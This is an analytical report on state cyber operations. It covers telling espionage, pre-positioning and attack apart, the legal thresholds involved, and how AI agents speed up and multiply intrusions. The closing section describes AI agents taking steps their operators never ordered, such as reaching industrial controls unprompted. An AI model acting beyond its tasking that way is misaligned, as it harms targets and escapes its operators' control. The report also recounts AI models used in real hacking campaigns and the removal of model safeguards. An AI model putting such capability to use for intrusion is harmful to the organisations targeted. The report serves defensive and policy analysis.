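# AI-enabled cyber operations between states: telling espionage, preparation and attack apart, and the risk of unintended escalation

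## How states use computer intrusions, and where AI comes in

Governments routinely break into one another's computer networks, usually to steal information and occasionally to prepare or carry out sabotage. Suppose engineers at a power company investigate an odd login and find that someone abroad has been inside their network for four months. The intruder has taken and damaged nothing as far as they can tell, but can reach the staff's passwords, the plans of the grid and the consoles that operators use to open and close circuit breakers. Government analysts conclude that the intruder works for a rival state, and a minister has to decide what the rival wants. It may only be learning how the grid works, it may be keeping access so that it can cut the power in a future crisis, or it may be about to cut the power now.

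The company in this example is imaginary, but engineers do make such discoveries. In February 2024 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) co-signed an advisory about Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that Western governments link to the Chinese state. The group had got into American critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water and transport that a country cannot do without. In a lecture at RUSI, a London defence institute, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne said that hostile states are behind three-quarters of the attacks on UK infrastructure (covered in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*).

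Officials and newspapers use "attack" for almost any intrusion, which hides the difference the minister cares about. Cyber espionage is entering a computer system without permission to copy information, leaving the system's functions intact. Pre-positioning, or preparation, is gaining and keeping access to a system to be able to disrupt or damage it later. A damaging attack disrupts, alters or destroys data, services or equipment.

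### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion starts with reconnaissance. The intruder works out which of the target's machines face the internet, what software they run and who works there. The intruder then gets in, usually by ordinary means. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* reports that 88 per cent of the incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's latest annual review began in one of four ways: the intruder exploited a flaw in a public-facing application, sent a phishing message (one that tricks somebody into handing over a password or opening a malicious file), misused a valid account, or came in through a remote-work service.

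The first computer an intruder breaks into is seldom the one they want, so they collect more passwords and permissions and move from computer to computer until they can reach the important ones. As they do, they gain more access, which is the ability to enter and act inside a target system. To keep this access, they must stay hidden, sometimes for years, and they may leave an implant, which is software that preserves the access or carries out later instructions.

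The intruder copies the data or causes an effect, which can be physical, only after these steps. In October 2026 hackers manipulated the refrigeration controls of French supermarkets, and some units warmed to above 50°C, according to Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028*. The shops had to throw the food away. Someone who only wanted to read the temperatures would probably have needed access to much the same system.

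Real intrusions are messier than this sequence. An intruder may copy documents early on to learn the layout of a network, and a saboteur needs those documents as much as a spy does. The engineers at the power company have discovered the intrusion halfway through, before the intruder has done anything that reveals its purpose. They can still guess at that purpose from what the intruder has and hasn't touched.

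### Who does this work

Signals intelligence agencies, which intercept communications, and military cyber commands carry out many of the computer intrusions states conduct. In the United States these are the National Security Agency and Cyber Command, which developed in the same headquarters under one officer who led both. Britain has GCHQ, the parent body of the NCSC, and a National Cyber Force that GCHQ set up with the Ministry of Defence. Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, has stolen politicians' emails and cut off electricity in Ukraine. In China, both the Ministry of State Security and the armed forces run operations. State and criminal hacking can also be hard to separate. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that a host government may direct or influence criminal groups, and that some of their members are state hackers moonlighting.

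The reasons for giving one agency both spying and sabotage are mostly practical. An agency that has spent a year working its way unnoticed into a rival's grid knows its layout, has the passwords and employs people who understand the system. A separate team that wanted to switch the grid off would have to repeat that work, and two teams in one network give the defenders twice as much to find. Lohn reviews 48 propositions about the character of cyber conflict collected by Jason Healey, Divyam Nandrajog and Robert Jervis. One is that attack is a "lesser included case" of espionage, meaning that whoever can spy inside a system already has most of what it takes to harm it. Making a breaker or a turbine fail in a chosen way still takes engineering that spying does not require.

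States also break into rivals' networks to defend themselves, by learning what the rivals' hackers can do and what they intend, and sometimes by disrupting an attack before it does damage. When a government finds foreign spies in its cyber command's computers, the other side may regard the intrusion as self-defence.

### Deterrence, signals, thresholds and escalation

The minister's problem is new in its details, but strategists have had words for its parts since long before computer networks.

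Deterrence means dissuading a rival from an act by convincing it that the act will fail or that the consequences will outweigh the benefits. If a government announces that it will respond to a blackout caused by hackers as it would to a bombing, and a rival decides not to attack the grid for that reason, deterrence has worked.

A signal is an act or statement meant to change what another state believes about the sender's intentions or resolve. For example, a government sends a signal when it expels diplomats after finding an intruder in its parliament's email.

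A threshold is a level of harm, or a kind of target, beyond which a state is expected to respond more forcefully. For instance, a government might tolerate the theft of diplomatic cables but respond to an operation that killed hospital patients with much more than a protest.

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or reach of a conflict. For example, a state escalates if it fires missiles in response to a cyber operation that disables its ports.

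Deterrence depends on the other state hearing the warning and believing it, and a threshold does little good unless both sides place it in roughly the same spot. Secret intrusions make both conditions hard to meet. The rival that broke into the power company meant to send no signal, because it hoped nobody would notice. The minister may still take the intrusion as a warning that the rival can turn off the power.

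Still, governments discover too many intrusions to treat each one as a crisis. ITPro reports that in the year to August 2026 the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. Its early-warning service notified 8,500 organisations of suspected compromises. Finding an intruder who has broken nothing would ordinarily lead to a clean-up and perhaps a diplomatic complaint, but the same discovery would be more alarming if the rival's troops were massing on a border.

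### What AI agents can do

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that plans and carries out a series of steps with little human direction. For example, an agent runs a test of a network's security, while a chatbot only explains how to do one. The agent tries something, reads the result and chooses the next step, and it can continue for hours.

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The two OpenAI models named in the title broke into a simulated company network that had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. They succeeded in every completed run without human help, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost 168 dollars, and GPT-6 Astra's took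 42.6 hours and cost 429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At the lower price, a thousand such runs would cost 168,000 dollars in model fees, which an intelligence agency could easily afford.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards, the network had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to incidents, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.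 The test is therefore good evidence about how well models can enter a network and widen their access, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they can stay hidden, which matters most to a spy. AISI's goal for the models was to gain administrative control of the company's research systems, which both a spy and a saboteur would want.

The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) gives the official British assessment of trends to 2028, drawing on classified intelligence and on industry, academic and open sources. The agency's annual review, published in November 2026, covers the same period. One part of it, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), says AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors are after but highly likely (roughly 80 to 90 per cent on the NCSC's scale) to make them faster and more efficient and let them work at greater scale. Eastern Eye reports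 that the agency sees AI helping attackers to pick targets, find weaknesses and write malicious code, and considers it highly likely that AI will be a more regular part of Russian and Chinese hacking by 2028.

Horne went further on China, saying that Beijing highly likely intends to use AI against Britain's critical infrastructure and is the best placed to do it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. Beijing has repeatedly denied such accusations. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* describes how Russian hackers have been adapting and retraining open-source models to suit their intelligence needs. Anyone who holds a copy of a model can try to train its safeguards away, so AISI's tests without safeguards were a fair approximation of what a state could have.

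This is partly an old trend speeding up. In May 2025 the NCSC was already warning that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its exploitation had shrunk to days. Horne puts much of the blame on weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for years and that attackers can now find in large numbers. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, though that figure does not separate attacks by states from attacks by criminals.

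### The argument that AI makes escalation likelier

If AI leaves the aims of states alone and multiplies their intrusions, more ministers will face the power company's puzzle, and they will face it more often. From there a worrying argument follows, in four steps:

1. The purposes of an intrusion are hard for the defender to tell apart.
2. AI makes them harder to tell apart and shortens the time a government has to decide.
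3. Signals between rivals therefore fail more often.
4. Unintended escalation becomes likelier.

In the power company's case, the intruder might have been inside for two days instead of four months, and nineteen other companies might report the same thing in the same week. This could be a burst of low-effort spying or the opening of an attack. The warning interval, the time between detecting an intrusion and the point when the intruder could use it to cause damage, might be only hours. The rival might say privately that it was only gathering intelligence, but it would say that in either case. If the minister then ordered an operation against the rival's networks to be safe, the rival, which had planned no attack, would see an attack coming.

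Every step of this argument is open to doubt. Defenders have AI too, and an agent that catches an intruder in the first week instead of the fourth month gives ministers more time. Lohn lists 44 ways in which AI may affect cyber conflict and finds no single answer to whether it will help offence or defence overall. Signals sent by hacking can fail more often only where states already relied on them, and it is not obvious that states ever relied on them much.

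The last step is the hardest to support with evidence, because a misreading does no harm until somebody acts on it. Healey, Nandrajog and Jervis collected several propositions about cyber conflict, including that it may invite escalation, miscalculation and instability, and that it escalates within cyberspace but has not yet escalated out of it. Both can be true, but the second describes operations that people planned and ran. It leaves open whether the same restraint will hold when AI agents do much of the work.

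## One kind of access, three purposes

The minister wants to know whether to call what the engineers found at the power company espionage, pre-positioning or a damaging attack. These categories depend on different kinds of fact. An operation counts as a damaging attack because of its effect, while access counts as pre-positioning because the intruder intends to do harm later. Espionage depends on both intention and effect, since the spy wants information and the system keeps working. Engineers can check whether the circuit breakers still work, but they can't check what a foreign official plans to do with them.

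Skingsley (2024), in *Cyber-rattling*, describes pre-positioning more narrowly, as installing code on a rival state's network so that hostile activity is possible later. But some state hackers leave almost no code behind and return using stolen passwords. They may be able to do as much harm as hackers who install code, so it makes more sense to define preparation by the access, however the intruder keeps it.

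### Effect, intention and capability

Analysts can classify an intrusion by what it has done, what its sponsor wants, or what the intruder could do with their current access. These criteria often lead to different classifications.

A test based on effects would classify the intruder in the power company as a spy because nothing has broken, but it would classify a saboteur the same way until the blackout began. The test is easy to apply, but it usually identifies an attack too late to help. Falsified data can delay this further by making a network look normal until the machines it controls start to fail.

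Espionage, preparation and attack differ in principle by the sponsor's intention, but the sponsor hides that intention and may not have settled on one. An agency can keep access to a power grid both because the grid's plans are of interest and because someone might later want to cut the power.

Capability is easier to investigate than intent, since engineers can list the passwords an intruder holds and the machines they give access to. But a test based on capability would label most competent spies as saboteurs, because spying already requires most of the access that sabotage needs. The test works better when analysts ask whether the intruder could cause one particular harm, such as wrecking a generator.

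Under the 2018 edition of *JP 3-12*, the American military's doctrine for cyber operations, planners classify a mission only by the intent of whoever orders it, and the actions within a mission only by their effects. That edition is the last public one. DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines ‘expeditionary cyberspace operations’* reports that the Pentagon revised the doctrine in December 2022 but restricted the new text to people with a defence department access card. In the 2018 edition, "exploitation" covers everything American operators do in foreign networks short of attack, including collecting intelligence, keeping access and putting capabilities in place for later. "Attack" starts when they noticeably degrade, disrupt or destroy something. An operator who copies a rival's documents and one who prepares the rival's grid for a blackout are therefore both doing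 exploitation.

The doctrine also warns that these planning terms may not fit adversaries' operations, because nobody can be certain of an adversary's intent. It says commanders who need a specific term for a foreign operation should choose one based on the operation's effects. The Americans therefore classify their own missions by intent but foreign operations by what they can observe. Rivals who find American hackers in their networks presumably also have to rely on what they can observe.

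### A purpose that changed, or never did: Ukraine 2015

On 23 December 2015 hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors, striking all three within half an hour. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes the attack based on American investigators' interviews with staff at six organisations. The companies believe the hackers had stolen working passwords beforehand. The hackers opened circuit breakers remotely, using remote-access tools already on the machines or the control system's own software. At the end they ran KillDisk, a program that erases files and stops computers from starting. They also sabotaged substation devices and backup power supplies, probably to slow the repairs. The investigators could not examine the technical evidence themselves,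 but the separate interviews matched.

Ukrainian officials soon blamed Russian security services, according to a joint study by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the power industry's information-sharing centre. The US government also attributed the operation to Russian state hackers in an update CISA published in July 2021.

The 23 December attack is easy to classify by any test, but the months before it are harder. According to eWeek's *Hackers Infiltrated Ukrainian Power Grid Months Before Cyber Attack*, the intruders were inside long before they operated a breaker. An engineer who had caught them in November would probably have found stolen passwords and signs of exploration, with everything still running. Judged by its effect, the intrusion at that point was espionage, but judged by the capability it gave the intruders, it was also preparation if the passwords opened the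 control software.

The malware would not have shown what the intrusion was for. All three companies were infected with BlackEnergy, which reportedly arrived in phishing emails, but CISA could not establish that it played any part in the blackout and pointed out that the attackers could have used any remote-access program. The same campaign reached three other organisations without affecting their operations. Those intrusions may have been for spying or backup access, or they may have been attacks that were called off. Even the purpose of the blackout is uncertain. *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, from CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, lists it as unknown and most likely a test.

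The intruders may have meant to cut the power from the day they got in, or they may have come to look around and received new orders in the autumn. An intruder's purpose can change without a second break-in, and the order to change it leaves no trace in the victim's network. A government can also lose interest in sabotage and keep the access for espionage. An analyst who correctly identifies an intruder as a spy in March may therefore be wrong by December, even without having missed any evidence.

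### SolarWinds and Salt Typhoon

In 2020 hackers hid a backdoor in Orion, network-management software made by the American company SolarWinds. Hollis and van Benthem (2021) point out in *What Would Happen If States Started Looking at Cyber Operations* that the backdoor let the hackers disable services and reboot machines as well as read data. It threatened about 18,000 users, but only a few hundred are publicly known to have been harmed, and public reporting suggests that the hackers only copied information. In April 2021 the United States formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, and Russia denied the accusation.

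Under the capability test, this operation was one of the largest acts of preparation on record, but it is better read as espionage. The best evidence is that the hackers picked out a small number of networks and took files, although they could have disrupted thousands. Investigators needed time to learn that, however. On the day of discovery, a minister would have known only that a foreign state might be able to shut down machines in 18,000 places.

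Salt Typhoon is the security industry's name for a group of hackers who broke into telecommunications companies and other networks around the world. The FBI says the group targeted more than 200 American companies in a campaign spanning 80 countries, according to SiliconANGLE's *FBI and allies warn Salt Typhoon cyber campaign has targeted 200 US* (2025). The NSA links the activity to three Chinese companies that supply the Ministry of State Security and the armed forces. China denies involvement.

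American and allied agencies call this espionage, and the stolen data supports that view. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) explains that the data can help Chinese intelligence track people's communications and movements around the world. Few company records are more useful to a spy than phone records. Yet the hackers also altered routers to keep long-term access, according to the FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025). Someone who can reconfigure a telephone company's router can often stop it passing traffic as well. When CISA (2025) announced the findings, it described hackers who target critical infrastructure to keep persistent, long-term access, a description that fits Volt Typhoon equally well.

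### Why American agencies called Volt Typhoon preparation

CISA, the NSA and the FBI reached the opposite conclusion about Volt Typhoon, a group that had also stayed hidden in infrastructure networks. In their February 2024 advisory, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, they judged with high confidence that the hackers were positioning themselves to disrupt physical systems. The agencies expected them to use the access in a major crisis or a war with the United States.

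They gave several reasons. The victims were mostly in communications, energy, transport and water, and some were small organisations that provide critical services to larger ones or to important places. The victims included organisations in Guam, the Pacific island where the United States has large military bases. Once inside a network, the hackers explored it and took passwords but otherwise did very little. They returned repeatedly for fresh passwords, and at one victim they probably copied the central password database from three servers over four years. They had kept their access to some networks for at least five years. Security companies had independently noticed the hackers stealing credentials and exploring networks without removing other data.

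The hackers also moved towards industrial controls. Companies usually separate their office computers from operational technology, the equipment that runs physical processes such as pumps and breakers. Volt Typhoon broke into the office side and then tested whether manufacturers' default passwords would work on machines on the operational side. In one confirmed case the hackers reached a control system and could have moved to another.

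This is good evidence that somebody wanted lasting access for its own sake. It is reasonable to infer that they also planned disruption, but this remains an inference. A military intelligence service that only wanted to know how American ports and railways work would hardly need to steal the same company's passwords for years while taking little else. The evidence came from the American agencies' work at victims' sites, so outsiders can check only part of it. The allies who joined the advisory made more limited judgements about their own infrastructure. Canada thought the direct threat was probably lower, while Australia and New Zealand said theirs could be vulnerable to similar activity.

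The Chinese government rejects the whole account. In 2024 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center argued that the hackers were a criminal ransomware gang and that American agencies had invented the link to the Chinese state. That position fits poorly with what Chinese officials reportedly said to American officials at talks in Geneva that December. The ransomware explanation is also weak on the published facts, because such gangs lock up data and demand payment, while these intruders waited for years without asking for anything.

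The tests sort the four operations as follows:

| Operation | By effect | By capability | By intention, as far as outsiders can judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, before 23 December 2015 | Espionage | Preparation | Unknown |
| Ukraine, on 23 December 2015 | Damaging attack | Damaging attack | Attack, perhaps as a test |
| SolarWinds | Espionage | Preparation | Espionage |
| Salt Typhoon | Espionage | Probably preparation | Espionage |
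| Volt Typhoon | Espionage | Preparation | Preparation |

Only the last column separates Volt Typhoon from Salt Typhoon, and everything in it is somebody's inference.

### What each clue is worth

The agencies' reasoning about Volt Typhoon started from the target. A small water utility holds few secrets compared with a foreign ministry, so spying doesn't readily explain an intrusion there. The choice of target is a useful clue, and the intruder can't easily disguise it. It is a poor guide when the target both holds secrets and serves as infrastructure, as a telephone network does. It can also mislead when the hackers want the utility only as a way into a better-protected customer.

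The data an intruder copies is better evidence of purpose, if the defenders can see what it is. Diplomatic correspondence suggests spying, but passwords and network plans are useful to anyone who wants to stay in the network, whatever their purpose. Logs may be missing, because Volt Typhoon selectively deleted them, and a company that never kept good logs can't tell whether an intruder took nothing or the company missed the theft. A short intrusion in which the intruder copies nothing is also poor evidence against spying, because a spy may not have started copying yet.

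Before any damage occurs, an intruder's closeness to industrial controls is probably the strongest clue that the purpose goes beyond espionage. A control room has some intelligence value, but trying passwords on live equipment risks discovery for little information. Distance from the controls is weaker evidence that no attack is planned, because an intruder who is still among the office computers may be only one login away. In the Ukrainian attack, the intruders reached the breakers through ordinary remote connections with valid passwords.

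The public is often alarmed when an intruder stays in a network for a long time, but a long stay alone is almost no evidence of preparation for an attack, because spies wait too. Five years in a network is unremarkable if the intruder has been copying documents throughout, but suspicious if they have kept renewing their access and collected almost nothing.

Destructive code is the strongest evidence that an intruder is preparing an attack, because a wiping program like KillDisk has little use in spying. Its absence proves very little, because an attacker can install it at the last moment to avoid the risk that security software might find it over the course of a year. In Ukraine, the hackers opened the breakers with legitimate software and ran KillDisk at the end. Volt Typhoon mostly used "living off the land" techniques, which means working with the administration tools already on a victim's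 computers.

Nearly all of these clues are better at raising suspicion than at removing it. A minister can learn that an intruder has touched the controls, but it is much harder to rule out that one ever will.

### How far a clue should change a minister's mind

Probability theory gives a way to work out what a clue is worth. Bayes' rule combines what somebody believed beforehand (the prior) with how much likelier the clue is under one explanation than the other (the likelihood ratio):

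*odds after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio*

The numbers below are illustrative. Nobody has measured these ratios for real intrusions, partly because governments rarely learn for certain what an intruder wanted.

Suppose that in quiet times a minister thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an intruder in the grid is preparing an attack and a 90 per cent chance that it is spying. The engineers then find a clue that is three times as likely to appear in preparation as in spying, say in 60 per cent of preparations and 20 per cent of spying operations. Of 100 such intrusions, 10 would be preparation and 90 spying, so the clue would appear in 6 preparations and 18 spying operations. The chance that the intruder is preparing an attack is now 6 in 24, or 25 per cent, so the minister should still think spying is more likely.

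Now suppose that the rival is moving troops and the minister starts with a 40 per cent estimate that the intrusion is preparation for an attack. The same clue turns up in 24 of the 40 preparations and 12 of the 60 spying operations, so the estimate rises to 67 per cent (24 of 36). The engineers' findings are the same in both cases, but the minister now believes that the rival is probably preparing an attack.

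Reassuring evidence works the same way. If the engineers find something three times more likely under espionage, the minister who began at 40 per cent should drop to 18 per cent. If it is only 1.5 times more likely, the figure falls to 31 per cent. Signs that an intruder has copied ordinary office files might be this weaker kind of evidence, since both a spy and a saboteur would copy them.

A clue with a ratio of one leaves the minister's suspicion unchanged. The weaker the evidence, the more the answer depends on troop movements, past behaviour and general distrust. Each side's attempts to protect itself can deepen that distrust, which scholars call the security dilemma. Two careful governments could therefore read the same forensic report and disagree without either making a mistake.

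Clues also overlap, so they are easy to count twice. Two independent clues, each with a likelihood ratio of three, have a combined ratio of nine and would raise the minister's estimate from 10 per cent to 50. But an intruder who picks a power company is already more likely to end up near a breaker. If the second clue mostly repeats the first, the estimate should be much closer to 25 per cent. The calculation also treats spying and preparation as alternatives, when the same agency may be doing both.

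### Where the law draws its line

International law has long left peacetime espionage largely unregulated. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* is an expert guide to how existing law applies to cyber operations. CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage* sets out the manual's rule that such spying does not in itself violate international law, though the method might. Most of the experts thought that calling an otherwise illegal operation espionage does not make it legal, while a minority thought that it sometimes does. The Pentagon's general counsel argued in 2020 that no treaty bans spying and that states spy too often for a customary ban to exist. Spying is still usually a crime under the target country's own law.

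Governments disagree about whether unauthorised access alone violates a state's sovereignty. France and the African Union hold that it does, whatever its effects, according to Lawfare. The United States does not regard remote operations on foreign computers as automatically unlawful, and Britain's attorney general said in 2022 that sovereignty is not a separate rule in cyberspace. A French minister could therefore call the intrusion itself a breach of international law, while a British minister would need to show more than unauthorised access.

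Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force between states. Schmitt and Pakkam (2024), in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, reviewed what governments have said about applying this to cyber operations and found that every state that has addressed the question looks at consequences. Many ask whether an operation's "scale and effects" match those of a conventional operation that would count as force. Poland's example is permanent and significant damage to a power plant, and Israel's is hacking a railway to make trains collide. A state may use force in self-defence only after an "armed attack", which most governments that have addressed the point take to mean the gravest uses of force. The United States is the exception and treats any unlawful use of force as enough.

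Dormant access has no such consequences, so on the common view it isn't force. Espionage is also an awkward label when the intruder shows little interest in information. Iheuwa (2025), in *From Silent Infiltration to Strategic Risk*, objects that most people would see a bomb hidden in a power plant as an imminent armed attack, while lawyers treat a dormant cyber capability in the same plant as an intrusion. The comparison is fair about the possible harm, but a stolen password is weaker evidence of a planned attack than a bomb is, because it has other uses.

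A government could try to fit preparation into the existing rules in a few ways. France accepts that an operation without physical damage may still be a use of force, depending on factors such as how deep the intrusion goes and what it targets. A government could therefore argue that an intrusion into the controls of a national grid qualifies, although states have not agreed on how to weigh these factors.

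A government might instead claim self-defence against an attack that has not yet happened. The traditional standard comes from an American letter of 1842 about a British raid on a ship, the *Caroline*. The need for self-defence must be so urgent that it leaves "no moment for deliberation". Most of the Tallinn experts thought this unworkable for computer attacks that can arrive in an instant. They would let a state act when the attacker has clearly committed itself to an armed attack and the victim is about to lose its last chance to defend itself effectively. Australia supports this version. The African Union's members call the question controversial and want it studied further.

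Volt Typhoon would probably not meet even the looser standard. The American agencies said the access was for use in a possible crisis, and a state that might attack one day has not clearly committed itself to attacking. Self-defence must also be necessary, and a government that has found the intruder can often just remove it. *Cyber Red Flags*, published by interface, places the campaign above political espionage and below armed conflict, and warns that international law may not allow states to take even coercive countermeasures against operations in that range.

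Hollis and van Benthem suggest using Article 2(4)'s ban on threats. Threats can be implicit, and lawyers can judge them from outward signs such as timing, repetition and the nature of the target, without having to establish what the intruders intend. On this view, an intrusion into a water-filtration plant deserves scrutiny even if the hackers have only copied data. But a threat normally has to reach whoever it threatens, and these intruders try to avoid notice. Hollis and van Benthem leave the exact threshold open.

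Iheuwa would change the rule so that any infiltration of nuclear command systems, national grid operations or water purification counts as a prohibited use of force, regardless of effect. A minister would then no longer have to guess the intruder's purpose. But a spy who entered one of those networks only to read would also be committing a use of force, and under the American view of self-defence any unlawful use of force can justify a necessary and proportionate forcible response. Iheuwa wants states to obtain independent technical verification or the agreement of allies before they classify an intrusion this way, but either takes time that a government in a crisis may not think it has.

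## What AI changes between gaining access and causing damage

A government that waits for technical proof, or for its allies to agree, needs to know how long it has before the intruder could do harm. At the imaginary power company, the intruder had been inside for four months without touching a breaker. It would have spent much of that time on work that people do slowly, such as reading documents, trying passwords and working out which machines connect to which. AI agents do this work faster and let one team pursue many targets at once. They use general-purpose tools, so a defender can infer little from the tools about what the intruder intends. Their operators can also give them a new task with a written instruction.

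### Less time between the stages

In November 2025 the American AI company Anthropic reported that hackers working for the Chinese state had used its model Claude against about 30 organisations. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* lists technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among the targets. People chose the targets and built the system that ran the agents, and the agents then did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The operation got into only a few of the targets. *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (Maschmeyer, 2026) notes that Claude sometimes made up passwords or presented public information as secret. Security researchers complained that Anthropic had left out the technical details they would need to check its account.

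Kaspersky, a Russian security company, timed each stage of a later campaign, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The hackers, who were probably Chinese speakers, targeted educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. They broke in by hand, explored for about a day, did nothing for two weeks and then put an AI agent in charge. The agent secured its foothold and examined the first computer within two minutes, then spent about five hours mapping the network. A few days later it moved to other machines, collected passwords and copied a database in less than an hour. It took three to four days to gain control of the administrators' accounts, but most of that was waiting, which hackers in a hurry could presumably have skipped.

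Microsoft has published even shorter times. In several cases, a group it calls Storm-0940 and links to China gained administrator-level access to a victim's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting the victim, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

AI did not cause all of this acceleration. The American security company CrowdStrike found that 88 per cent of the exploits of publicly disclosed flaws it recorded in the first half of 2026 came within 48 hours of release. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike thinks the pattern began before hackers had the most advanced models to help them look for flaws.

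All these times measure only how long the intruder took to gain control of the important accounts. A saboteur would then still have to work out how to do harm. A university is also usually easier to break into than a defence ministry.

### Many targets at once

A state about to start a war would want to disable many targets at once, so defenders have reason to worry when several ministries, telephone companies and arms manufacturers find the same intruder in the same week. But ordinary spying with AI agents can produce the same pattern.

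On 17 October 2026 a group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda began using ARTEX, a freely available program that connects a language model to hacking tools and splits an intrusion among several agents. Help Net Security reports that over the next 11 days the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries in Europe, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, as well as telecommunications providers. The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026) mentions 19 American organisations in fields including defence, nuclear energy and finance. CrowdStrike links the group to China and regards it as an espionage group.

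It is unclear how many of these intrusions succeeded. CrowdStrike confirmed that the hackers had gone on to work inside nine of the organisations. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), it also gave a looser figure of about 140, which counts cases where its evidence is only moderately strong. CrowdStrike sells protection against such intrusions, so nine is the safer number until it publishes more. The pace is easier to establish. Adam Meyers, who runs the company's work on hostile groups, said a person at a keyboard typically sends up to 40 commands an hour, while the agents could exceed 1,500.

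Broad targeting predates AI agents. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a Chinese contractor whose scanning platform searched for weaknesses on an industrial scale for years before anyone gave the job to an AI agent. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted 2.63 million intrusion attempts a day in 2025, and the officials and executives Lee met there in July 2026 mentioned such figures without much alarm. But scanning takes less effort than any other stage of an intrusion. To work inside dozens of organisations at once, a state used to need dozens of skilled people, and it would have reserved them for important work.

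The more often these campaigns happen, the more often one will coincide with a crisis by chance. If a rival runs one 11-day campaign a year, at times unrelated to politics, a crisis that begins on a random day has a 3 per cent chance of falling inside it (11 days in 365). If the rival runs one a month, the chance is 36 per cent (132 days in 365). The timing is not always random, though. Taiwan's security bureau says that some Chinese hacking has been synchronised with military drills, as The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July* reports, so a minister in Taipei who sees both at once can't assume it is a coincidence.

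Governments can get used to broad campaigns, as Taiwan's seems to have done. CrowdStrike counted about 45 intrusions by hackers using AI agents in September 2026, and had already counted 126 for October when it reported. Officials who see that many every month will stop treating a broad campaign as a sign of war, and may be slow to recognise a campaign that does signal war.

### General-purpose tools

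Investigators have traditionally learned a good deal from the software that hackers leave behind. An agency that writes its own malware tends to reuse it, and a program built for one make of industrial controller has few uses in spying. Finding ARTEX, which uses AI agents to automate cyberattacks, doesn't help investigators work out who the attacker is or what they intend. The FBI warned in November 2026 that many kinds of hackers were using it, and The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) describes cases that range from thefts of personal data from South Korean financial institutions to the compromise of a backup service with more than 2,250 downstream customers. CrowdStrike thinks one person in China probably carried out the South Korean thefts. iTnews reports that Google has also seen extortion gangs use the program. Its developer withdrew the code in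 October, but copies still circulate.

An engineer who finds traces of ARTEX at the power company therefore learns that the intruder uses AI agents, but almost nothing about what the intruder wants. The traces are about equally likely to appear whether the intruder is spying, preparing an attack or carrying one out.

Custom software can be just as uninformative. *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) discusses a group that spies on governments in Central Asia, which the security company Bitdefender calls SilkParasite. The group's implants are small at first, and the hackers add functions only when they need them, so an implant may do nothing but wait for additions when engineers find it.

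AI can make hackers harder to identify from the traces they leave, but for the most skilled hackers this is the smallest of the changes it brings. Volt Typhoon already worked mostly with the tools it found on its victims' computers, which left investigators little evidence. The change matters more for everyone else, because criminals and intelligence services can now leave similar traces.

### New orders, and steps nobody ordered

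In the Vapor Panda campaign, a human operator set the goals and gave instructions at decision points, and the AI agents chose the commands. The operator could presumably have switched the agents from copying mailboxes to looking for the controls of a power station. A human team can also get new orders, as the intruders in Ukraine may have in 2015, but its managers might have to find people with different skills and explain the network to them. An agent that has already mapped the network needs only the new instruction, although it may well fail at the new task.

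Agents also take steps that their operators never specified. CrowdStrike saw them switch to another route whenever one failed. Before any damage occurs, the defender's best clue to an intruder's intent is probably how close the intruder is to industrial controls, and this behavior makes that clue less reliable. A person who tries passwords on live equipment has presumably decided that the risk is worth taking. An agent told only to learn about a country's energy supply might reach the same equipment because a password happened to work there. The operator might not know, and the defenders would see what looked like preparation for an attack. An agent could even act with no order at all, which raises the further question of who is responsible.

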